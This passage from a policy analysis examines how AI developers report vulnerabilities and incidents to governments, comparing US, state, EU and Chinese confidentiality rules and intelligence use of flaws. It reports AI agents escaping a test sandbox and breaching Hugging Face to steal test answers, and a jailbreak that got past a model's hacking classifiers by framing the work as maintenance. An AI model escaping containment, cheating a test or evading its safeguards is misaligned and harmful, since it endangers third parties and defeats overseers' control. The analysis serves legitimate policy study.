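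Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the protections through 2035 as part of a defence bill, DiMolfetta reported in November (*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure on social media companies. Material shared while the Act is in force stays protected if the Act later expires, but material shared during a lapse is protected only if Congress makes the renewal retroactive. A company sharing material during a lapse can't know whether Congress will do so.

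CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) cites a legislative staffer's prediction that expiry could reduce the flow of threat information by 80% to 90%. Daniel, however, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from sharing. His observation is better evidence about short extensions than about a permanent expiry, because the Act was in force for most of that year.

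If the Act lapses, a company can still use PCII and Exemption 4, but neither replaces the Act's protection from lawsuits. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, recommends checking whether contracts or a programme's own terms can make up for the lost protection. A contract can require the parties to keep information secret, but it can't stop an outsider from suing.

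### Reporting through CISA's playbook

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) describes a voluntary way to report AI flaws through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the agency's partnership with companies and other governments. A company fills in a checklist covering what happened, how it found the problem, which systems and users are affected, and what it has done to fix it. It then contacts the Collaborative by email or through CISA's encrypted web form. A working example of the flaw that is not already public should go through CISA's vulnerability reporting page because it is sensitive.

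CISA staff check the report, remove identifying details and combine it with other information. They may share it with industry, other agencies and foreign partners, within the limits of its Traffic Light Protocol label. They may also warn victims or publish advice on detecting the attack.

The checklist includes details that developers usually guard closely, such as the model's architecture and training data, as well as the adversarial prompt and the model's response. The 2015 Act protects background information only if it is necessary to describe the threat, so a developer that completes every line could disclose commercial secrets that the Act does not cover. CISA accepts incomplete checklists, so the developer can omit these details or offer them later if the agency explains why it needs them.

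CISA excludes AI safety risks to human life and health from the playbook. Developer A from the earlier example could use the playbook to report the flaws its model found in business software, and probably the jailbreak that made the model attack that software. If the same jailbreak produced advice about pathogens, A would have to report that to CAISI by another route and rely mainly on Exemption 4.

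### Compulsory reports to California and New York

State laws require developers to make some reports. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow on 1 January 2027.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What developers report | Critical safety incidents; large developers also summarise catastrophic risks from using their models internally | Critical safety incidents |
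| Deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in an imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Public records | Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt | State records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and details that would endanger computer security |

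The Hugging Face incident that METR investigated showed how narrow the duty to report is. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity and placed the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI revealed its models' role five days later.

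Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the research group LawAI, concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this under the California, New York or Illinois laws. All three define a critical safety incident in the same way, with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth requires three things:

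- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The way it did so demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The agents had bypassed their restrictions, but public reports did not show whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the second condition was arguably met. Arnold and Llerena thought the third was the hardest to satisfy, because the breach did limited financial damage and came nowhere near the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses the laws describe.

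They may have underestimated the case for reporting. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, if these could cause catastrophic harm. An agent that does both is some evidence of such a risk, even if its first victim loses little. But their wider criticism is persuasive, because a developer can't always tell whether a model was deceptive without an investigation. Even a compulsory report needs little more than the date and a short summary, which would not have explained how secure the sandbox was or how quickly OpenAI noticed the escape.

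SB 53's narrow reporting duty makes confidentiality less certain. The law's public records exemption covers reports made under it, so a developer that voluntarily reports an event outside the law's definition of a reportable incident may have to rely on California's general exemptions instead. Before sending such a report, the developer should ask the Office of Emergency Services how the office will treat it.

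### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives providers between two and fifteen days to submit a first report, depending on the harm. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting.

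Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the law to keep trade secrets, source code and information affecting public security confidential. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must protect it against cyberattacks and delete it when they no longer need it. A similar duty to delete might have kept chemical plants' files out of CISA's 2024 breach.

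Companies that sign the Code give the AI Office full versions of their safety policies and model reports, redacting only what national security laws require. If they publish summaries, they may remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards if made public. The Code relies on Article 78 to protect what the AI Office receives, so it adds little legal protection of its own.

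Several groups may see a file, including AI Office staff, independent experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model, and national authorities that need the information for their work. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) also permits sharing with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements, which could let American officials learn about incidents that their own laws do not require companies to report.

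Unlike the 2015 Act, Article 78 does not prevent regulators from using a report against the company that sent it. The AI Office can use a model report to investigate the company that submitted it, and the Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### How the protections compare

| | Public release | Onward sharing | Use in enforcement | Penalties for leaks |
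|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA Exemption 4 | Agency may refuse | The exemption sets no limit | Allowed | Up to a year in prison for revealing trade secrets |
| PCII | Barred | Officials protecting infrastructure, and Congress | No direct use in civil cases; criminal cases allowed | Up to a year in prison |
| 2015 Act | Barred | Seven federal bodies, and possibly others | Not against lawful activities; some criminal cases allowed | Sanctions for knowing and wilful misuse |
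| State AI laws | Exempt in California; partly protected in New York | California may tell the governor, legislators and federal officials | Allowed | SB 53 sets none for officials |
| EU AI Act | Restricted, but people can request EU documents | National authorities, experts and some foreign regulators | Allowed | Staff discipline and possible damages |

Several of these protections suit a company worried mainly about publicity. The 2015 Act and PCII are better for a company more worried about punishment, but neither clearly covers a jailbreak that produces biological weapons advice. A company that uses either one must still make any compulsory report, and the regulator that receives that report can use it.

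### Courts, legislators and informal briefings

These laws offer less protection from a court than from a member of the public. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold material from a FOIA requester, but it does not by itself override a judge's order to produce documents. Someone suing a developer can also demand the developer's own copy of a report. The 2015 Act preserves any legal privilege the developer already had, but it does not make an ordinary engineering report privileged. The developer can ask the judge to limit who reads the document, but the other side's lawyers and technical experts will usually have to see it.

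FOIA does not let agencies withhold information from Congress, and the PCII law expressly allows disclosure to congressional committees. The 2015 Act also preserves whistleblowers' rights, including the right to take evidence of wrongdoing to Congress. Members of Congress have constitutional immunity for what they say in debate, so a company would have little remedy if a member read a jailbreak into the record. If a committee asks about a vulnerability, the agency should offer a briefing or supervised viewing before handing over a working example.

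Informal briefings are easier to control, but companies may neglect the paperwork. If a developer telephones the NSA about a weakness in encryption, an official's notes of the call are a government record. Exemption 4 can cover what the developer said, especially if the official promised confidentiality, but it applies less clearly to the official's own conclusions. Unless the developer has already reported the weakness through a protected channel, the 2015 Act does not protect it from lawsuits over the call.

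A developer can avoid most of these problems by asking for an assurance of confidentiality at the start of the call and confirming it by email the same day. The email should identify the confidential subjects without repeating the technical details. If the weakness affects infrastructure, the developer can also send CISA the written statement needed for PCII protection.

### How much the public should learn

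The best argument for secrecy is that companies share less when sharing can hurt them. CNAS describes how a financial industry group learned of the ILOVEYOU virus in May 2000 hours before the government did, but did not directly alert the relevant agencies. The virus caused billions of dollars in damage. The case illustrates the harm that silence can do, but fear of publicity may not have been the reason for it. Another argument for secrecy, whatever companies' motives are, is that publishing a working example of an attack helps attackers.

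Arnold and Llerena argue for public disclosure. After the Hugging Face breach, academics, rival companies' employees and independent critics identified questions that OpenAI's summary left unanswered, such as what instructions the agents had received and whether OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs. Most of these people work outside government and would never have seen a confidential report. Secrecy can also protect an agency that received a warning and did not act on it.

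Officials can meet much of this need without publishing how the attack works. Once users are safe, officials could disclose what kind of safeguard failed, how long the developer took to notice and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. SB 53 requires California to publish anonymised summaries of incident reports every year, starting in 2027. But there are so few frontier developers that readers may guess which one a summary describes, so a company deciding whether to volunteer a report should assume it will be identified.

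## Government use of reported flaws for intelligence

Most of these laws keep a developer's report from the public, but few limit what intelligence agencies may do with it. A government that learns of an unfixed flaw can help repair it, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers. It can't do both for long, because a patch protects the government's targets as well as its own citizens.

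The NSA built an attack tool called EternalBlue around a flaw in Windows. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency used the tool for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool, and in May hackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disabled computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. A flaw reported by a company could cause the same kind of damage if an agency kept it secret, though the NSA did not learn of the Windows flaw that way.

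Officials who want to keep some flaws secret argue that they need those flaws to watch terrorists and hostile governments. This argument weakens as AI makes it easier for others to find the same flaws.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

American agencies decide whether to disclose or keep a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. The United States Government (2017) published its charter after critics complained that attackers had exploited flaws the government had withheld. The charter favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. The process works as follows:

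1. An agency with a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to the process's secretariat, and recommends either disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Those with a stake in the flaw have five business days to respond.
3. If they disagree with the recommendation, they have seven business days to reach a consensus.
4. If they can't, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that objects can take the matter to the National Security Council.
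5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the product's maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board, including Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security as well as Defense and the CIA. The NSA runs the secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, so an agency with much to gain from keeping flaws secret also handles the board's administration.

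The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage an attack could do, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence or law enforcement, and considers whether agencies could get the same information another way. It also considers the harm to the government's relations with industry and other countries if its knowledge of the flaw became public.

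The exceptions are broad. Agreements with foreign governments or private companies can restrict disclosure, and so can sensitive operations, but the details are in a classified annex. Such an agreement might work like the one the FBI made in 2016, before the charter existed. The FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

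Published figures give little indication of how often the government keeps flaws secret. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91% of the vulnerabilities it found, but it did not say how long it had used them first. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process in 2023, ten of which it had withheld in earlier years. The government did not publish how many it kept secret.

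### Company reports and flaws found by AI

The charter is ambiguous about whether it covers flaws that companies report. It applies when the government "obtains knowledge of" a new vulnerability, which could include reading a company's report. But its stated purpose is to disclose vulnerabilities "discovered by" the government, which suggests a narrower scope. The charter also exempts flaws that security researchers find and intend to disclose quickly. That exemption would probably cover a report sent to CISA for help coordinating a repair.

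The exemption is useful because it prevents the board from voting to keep the flaw secret, but it does not forbid an agency from exploiting the flaw before the maker fixes it. To prevent that, a company would need a separate rule limiting what the agency may use the report for.

The charter makes no distinction between flaws found by people and flaws found by AI models. If an agency used a model to find an unknown flaw in business software, the flaw would enter the process like any other. Jailbreaks fit the process less well. A jailbreak that makes an AI agent leak its user's files exposes a weakness in an information system, but one that produces dangerous biology advice may not. And when a developer reports a jailbreak of its own model, the vendor already knows about the flaw, so the government has no one left to notify. The agency receiving the report could still try the technique on a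 foreign company's model.

Flaws in NSA-approved cryptographic functions follow a separate route. Government staff who find one report it to the NSA, which then submits it to the process, so the agency best able to exploit the flaw learns of it before the board does.

In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Daniel argue that the process must change to handle the coming surge of AI-discovered vulnerabilities. Daniel was the White House cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama. The volume could overwhelm a board that deliberates over individual flaws, and yearly reviews may be too slow. RAND's older estimate put the chance of a withheld flaw being rediscovered within a year at about 5.7%. If AI gives outsiders even a 1% chance of finding the flaw each week, the yearly chance is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%.

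### China's 48-hour rule

Chinese law leaves companies much less choice about whether to tell the state. A regulation that took effect on 1 September 2021 requires software and hardware makers to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them, whether or not a patch exists. Reports must include the product's name and version, the flaw's technical characteristics and its likely effects. The regulation also bars researchers from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

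Three months later the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. An Alibaba engineer had reported Log4Shell to Apache, the American foundation that maintains the affected software, but Alibaba Cloud had not promptly told the ministry. The suspension was mild, but it showed other companies that officials expected to hear about serious flaws early.

Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in the Atlantic Council report *Sleight of Hand*, traced where the reports go next. The ministry shares them with CNCERT/CC, the national centre for responding to cyberattacks. CNCERT/CC in turn shares vulnerability information with partners that include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a security company that has worked for the military. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others:

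| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Makers must report technical details within 48 hours | The text of the regulation |
| The industry ministry shares reports with CNCERT/CC | Chinese government documents and websites |
| State security is among CNCERT/CC's partners | Chinese descriptions of the partnership |
| State security sees useful details before makers release patches | An inference from these connections |
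| Chinese hackers exploit flaws because companies reported them | An inference from the pattern of attacks; the report identifies no flaw traced from a company's report to an attack |

In 2022, Microsoft said that a rise in Chinese groups' use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the regulation's first full year. The timing is suggestive, but the rise could also have come from better hackers, more buying of exploits or better detection by defenders. The documented connections are still a good reason for caution, because a sender can't see what happens to a report after the ministry receives it. Microsoft has already limited the early warnings it gives Chinese partners in its MAPP programme.

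The regulation also affects developers outside China. If a developer's model finds a flaw in a Chinese company's router and the developer tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer has to tell the ministry within two days. A Chinese AI developer warned about its own model might have the same duty, although it is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a product vulnerability.

### Article 14 of the EU Cyber Resilience Act

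The European Union took a narrower approach. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a vulnerability in their products once they have reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. A company does not have to report a flaw that its own researchers or AI models find unless someone is exploiting it. The Act generally does not cover services that run only on a developer's servers, as many chatbots do.

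| Deadline | What the manufacturer sends |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | An early warning, including the EU countries where it knows the product is available |
| 72 hours after learning of it | General information about the product, the flaw and the attack, any protective steps, and how sensitive the information is |
| 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | A full description of the flaw, its severity, the fix and any information about the attacker |

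Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, with a final report a month after the 72-hour notice.

Manufacturers file reports through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes at once to ENISA and to one country's computer security incident response team, which normally passes it to its counterparts in the countries where the product is sold. The team may delay this for justified cybersecurity reasons, such as a coordinated disclosure already under way, but only for as long as strictly necessary, and it must tell ENISA why.

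In particularly exceptional cases, ENISA too receives only general information at first. The manufacturer has to indicate either that attackers have exploited the flaw only in the country whose team received the report, that sharing would harm that country's essential interests, or that further circulation would itself create an imminent high risk. That country's team still gets the report, so these exceptions limit how many people learn of the flaw but don't keep it from government altogether.

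More than 50 security experts objected to an earlier draft in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that dozens of government bodies would have access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which thieves might steal and intelligence agencies might use. They also feared that early reporting would disrupt cooperation between researchers and manufacturers. They wanted lawmakers to drop the reporting requirement, or else ban offensive use of the reports and start the reporting deadline only after a fix was public.

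Supporters of early reporting reply that attackers already know about these flaws, so waiting for a fix would mainly keep defenders uninformed. The final law also reduces the danger by requiring only general information in the first 72 hours and by allowing national teams to delay sharing it further. These points answer much of the objection about leaks but are less convincing about intelligence agencies. A flaw that one criminal group knows about can still be useful to a government that didn't know about it, and even a general description can show a skilled team where to look. Lawmakers also left out the explicit ban on offensive use that the experts wanted.

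### How Anthropic disclosed the HAWK attack

Flaws in cryptography are especially valuable to spies because one weakness can expose many products at once. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a flaw in HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review as a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. This was an easy case because nobody had deployed HAWK. Claude Mythos Preview found a previously unexploited symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK relies on. For the smallest version, this cut the estimated work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

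Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026, giving them at least several weeks' notice before publication. It also asked academics to check its findings and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it alerted NIST's public mailing list and published the full method with demonstration code, so anyone could then examine the attack.

Anthropic recognised that this would be harder for cryptography in everyday use, and called on academics, companies and governments to work out what researchers should do if a model broke such cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI soon had to decide what to do without an agreed procedure.

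### The dispute over encryption research

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

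Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement. They wrote that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's new quantum-resistant standards, and that they had stressed to officials the need to move "responsibly and quickly". They were also planning to replace vulnerable encryption in their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The statement did not name the affected algorithms or mention a request to stop research.

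The New York Times reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused cryptography research at the NSA's request. Reuters reported that Google had also stopped, in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two anonymous sources said the NSA was considering further rules: security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limits on what commercial users could do, and a "first look" for the agency at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

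On 8 December, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). Denying that it was slowing AI in general is consistent with having asked for a pause in one field. VandeHei separately reported a request, so officials probably did ask, though the terms remain unclear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that deciding "who sees what when" in this research was properly the government's job.

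None of this is evidence that the NSA exploited the companies' findings. Its public warning pushed people away from vulnerable encryption, which it would be unlikely to do if it mainly wanted to keep reading their messages. But VandeHei dated the private discussions to the summer, and the companies are withholding their exact discovery dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the government knew before it warned anyone. The joint statement also does not mention the VEP.

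Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that only people with access to classified information could say whether the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the companies did. He also argues that secrecy has left defenders guessing. One cryptographer tried to infer the broken algorithm from the methods that the NSA told operators to remove, and another passed on a tip from an unnamed source. NIST (2026), which sets civilian encryption standards, issued a short statement a day after the NSA. By Soghoian's account, the statement named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private findings.

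Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, thinks researchers may need to delay publishing a discovery while others assess it and prepare defences, but that governments should not slow the research itself. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that encryption becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field's growth. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement, which suggests that they disliked a long pause even if they had agreed to one.

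Her argument is strong against an open-ended pause but weaker against a brief halt. One of Reuters' sources said that the halt had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates concern AI in general, not cryptography, but they suggest how quickly a pause could use up any lead. However, completed research can be stolen, and a company may need a few weeks to secure its results before producing more. A pause should therefore have an end date and a list of what the company must do before resuming work.

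### Safeguards against offensive use

A ban on offensive use would address the conflict of interest most directly. The 2015 Act partly imposes such a ban, because its list of permitted uses does not include general foreign intelligence gathering. But the Act does permit uses that prevent specific threats, such as terrorism, and an agency might interpret that permission too broadly. A ban is also hard to enforce against people who work in secret. An agency caught exploiting a reported flaw could claim to have found it independently, and an inspector could test that claim only with dated records of what the agency knew before the report arrived. Any ban would also have to cover contractors and foreign partners who receive copies.

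The independence of a civilian body that receives reports depends on what it must share with other agencies. China's industry ministry is also a civilian body. In the United States, CISA's automated system forwards reports to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helps companies defend themselves, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. A clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle would have the same weakness unless its rules stopped intelligence agencies from searching its records of unfixed flaws.

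Separation can work for most jailbreaks and software flaws, because CAISI or CISA can deal with them without a code-breaking agency. It is less practical for encryption flaws, which may require the NSA's expertise. In that case, officials could limit the report to named people on the agency's defensive side and bar them from sharing it with colleagues who run intelligence operations. The agency would still have to police itself, but an inspector could check whether it had followed these restrictions.

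Waiting to report a flaw until a fix exists removes much of its value to spies, but not all of it, because users may not install the fix. The WannaCry ransomware spread two months after Microsoft released its patch because many users had not installed it. Waiting also fails when the government has to help with the repair. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, so a company that waited for the fix would tell officials too late for them to organise the work. When attackers are already using a flaw, officials also need an early warning to protect possible victims. The European approach of sending a general description first and the details later is better for such cases, provided that officials don't demand the details informally.

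Telling the vendor at the same time as the government is the easiest safeguard for a developer to adopt, because it usually needs no permission. The vendor can begin a repair, and no agency can decide on its own to keep the flaw from the people who could fix it. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI's disclosure plan goes further by letting software maintainers decide who learns first. Weaknesses in encryption have no single vendor, but a developer can notify the standards body and the maintainers of the main cryptographic libraries. The NSA's proposed "first look" would undermine this safeguard if the agency could also delay the other notices. Any such rule should limit the delay to a short period, after which the company may warn the people who have to make the repair.

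Notifying a vendor does not keep a flaw from the vendor's government if the vendor must report it. If a flaw affects manufacturers in several countries, the sender could tell those covered by China's reporting rule no more than 48 hours before the joint release. The Chinese ministry that receives the reports would then have little time to exploit the flaw, but the manufacturers would also have little time to prepare a patch. The sender cannot delay notice this way if the flaw is only in one Chinese company's product, because that company must write the fix.

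## When a report leads to restrictions: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Officials who receive a report may also act against the product it concerns. In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models a day after Amazon's chief executive told officials about a jailbreak. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

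Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were built on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the public, and Anthropic protected it with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block many harmless requests as well.

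Officials already distrusted Anthropic. The company had wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled it a supply chain risk when the talks failed. In the spring, officials approved a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

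### From launch to shutdown

Much of what is known about the next four days comes from people who spoke anonymously to reporters. The most detailed accounts come from Herrera and Nolan, from Axios in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, and from Cai and Haslett (2026) in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*. Anthropic gave its own version on the evening of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

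| Eastern time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic |
| 9 to 11 June | Amazon's researchers get past a Fable 5 safeguard and tell Anthropic | Herrera and Nolan, who give no exact time |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Unnamed people familiar with Amazon |
| 11 June, evening, to 12 June, morning | At least five other companies call senior officials | Unnamed sources only |
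| 12 June, morning | Senior officials meet to discuss the model | Unnamed officials |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models | An unnamed Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter imposing export controls | Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Axios |

The controls required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

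Accounts differ on how Amazon came to raise the matter. Herrera and Nolan's sources said that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on a call scheduled to discuss something else, and that White House officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent. A source told Cai and Haslett that Amazon was answering a request for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, not only Anthropic's. Amazon said publicly that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

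The report of calls from other companies is weaker evidence because Axios did not name the companies or describe what they told officials. The companies may have had their own findings or only repeated Amazon's.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small, inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak had unblocked only work in the safety margin, which classifiers block even though it is probably harmless.

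Anthropic also asked for an outside opinion from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, she explained that the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the work as routine maintenance. She considered this ordinary defensive work and thought that any attempt to block it would make the model worse for defenders.

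Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic had chosen her, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. Anthropic's choice of her also annoyed the White House, where officials saw her as a "radical Democrat", according to an unnamed source in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A reviewer acceptable to both sides might have had more influence, even after reaching the same conclusion.

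David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the government's decision. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the statement he posted on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full abilities of Mythos. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

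Anthropic and the officials were partly assessing different risks. Anthropic measured how much this jailbreak helped an attacker, which was very little. Officials worried about how much the next one might help, since the same underlying model powered Mythos 5. Their worry was reasonable, but Amazon's finding was weak evidence for it. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks, and the company, the US and British governments and others had not found a universal one in thousands of hours of testing. If a narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall, no developer could keep such a model on sale.

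### Whether Anthropic refused to act

The administration complained mainly about Anthropic's attitude. An unnamed source told Axios that there was a "lack of seriousness" about the release, and that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access. Another said the company initially maintained that this was "not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem, and Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

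Even the length of the conversation is disputed. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Herrera and Nolan's source said the warning came without earlier signs that the government saw a national security threat. Anthropic probably refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, since its public statement rejected the case for a recall, but that is different from refusing to fix it. No lasting fix was possible in 90 minutes, and the one that officials eventually accepted took more than two weeks.

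The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026, carrying a Reuters story). In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) quoted an unnamed source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. If this suspicion drove the decision, Anthropic spent the afternoon of 12 June responding to the wrong concern.

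### Where the transfer went wrong

The parties had no shared scale for rating severity, and Anthropic and its partners began drafting one only afterwards. One side could therefore call the finding minor while the other called it a national security threat, and neither had to justify its rating against common criteria.

Anthropic also had to respond to evidence it had not received in writing. It said on 12 June that the government had described the jailbreak only orally and that the letter contained no specifics about the security concern. Anthropic had a report it believed was the basis for the order, but could not be sure.

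The warning also reached politicians before the specialists at CAISI, whose job is to test models. Bessent was the first senior official to hear the details from Jassy. Quartz (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that President Trump personally authorised the restriction. Once a president has approved a decision, a testing institute will find it harder to report that the warning was overstated.

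Amazon had commercial interests in the outcome. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and develops competing models. A shutdown would hurt its investment and cloud sales but might help its own models, so these interests gave it no obvious motive. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected his warning to lead to export controls.

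The government acted before the two sides had reviewed the evidence together. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that he referred questions about that analysis to CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision. Their review was not required because Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. An unnamed official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the government had run its own tests, but did not say whether it ran them before sending the letter.

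The legal basis was uncertain too. Export law covers technology that leaves the country or reaches a foreign national. According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreign user's prompt. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

### What better safeguards would have changed

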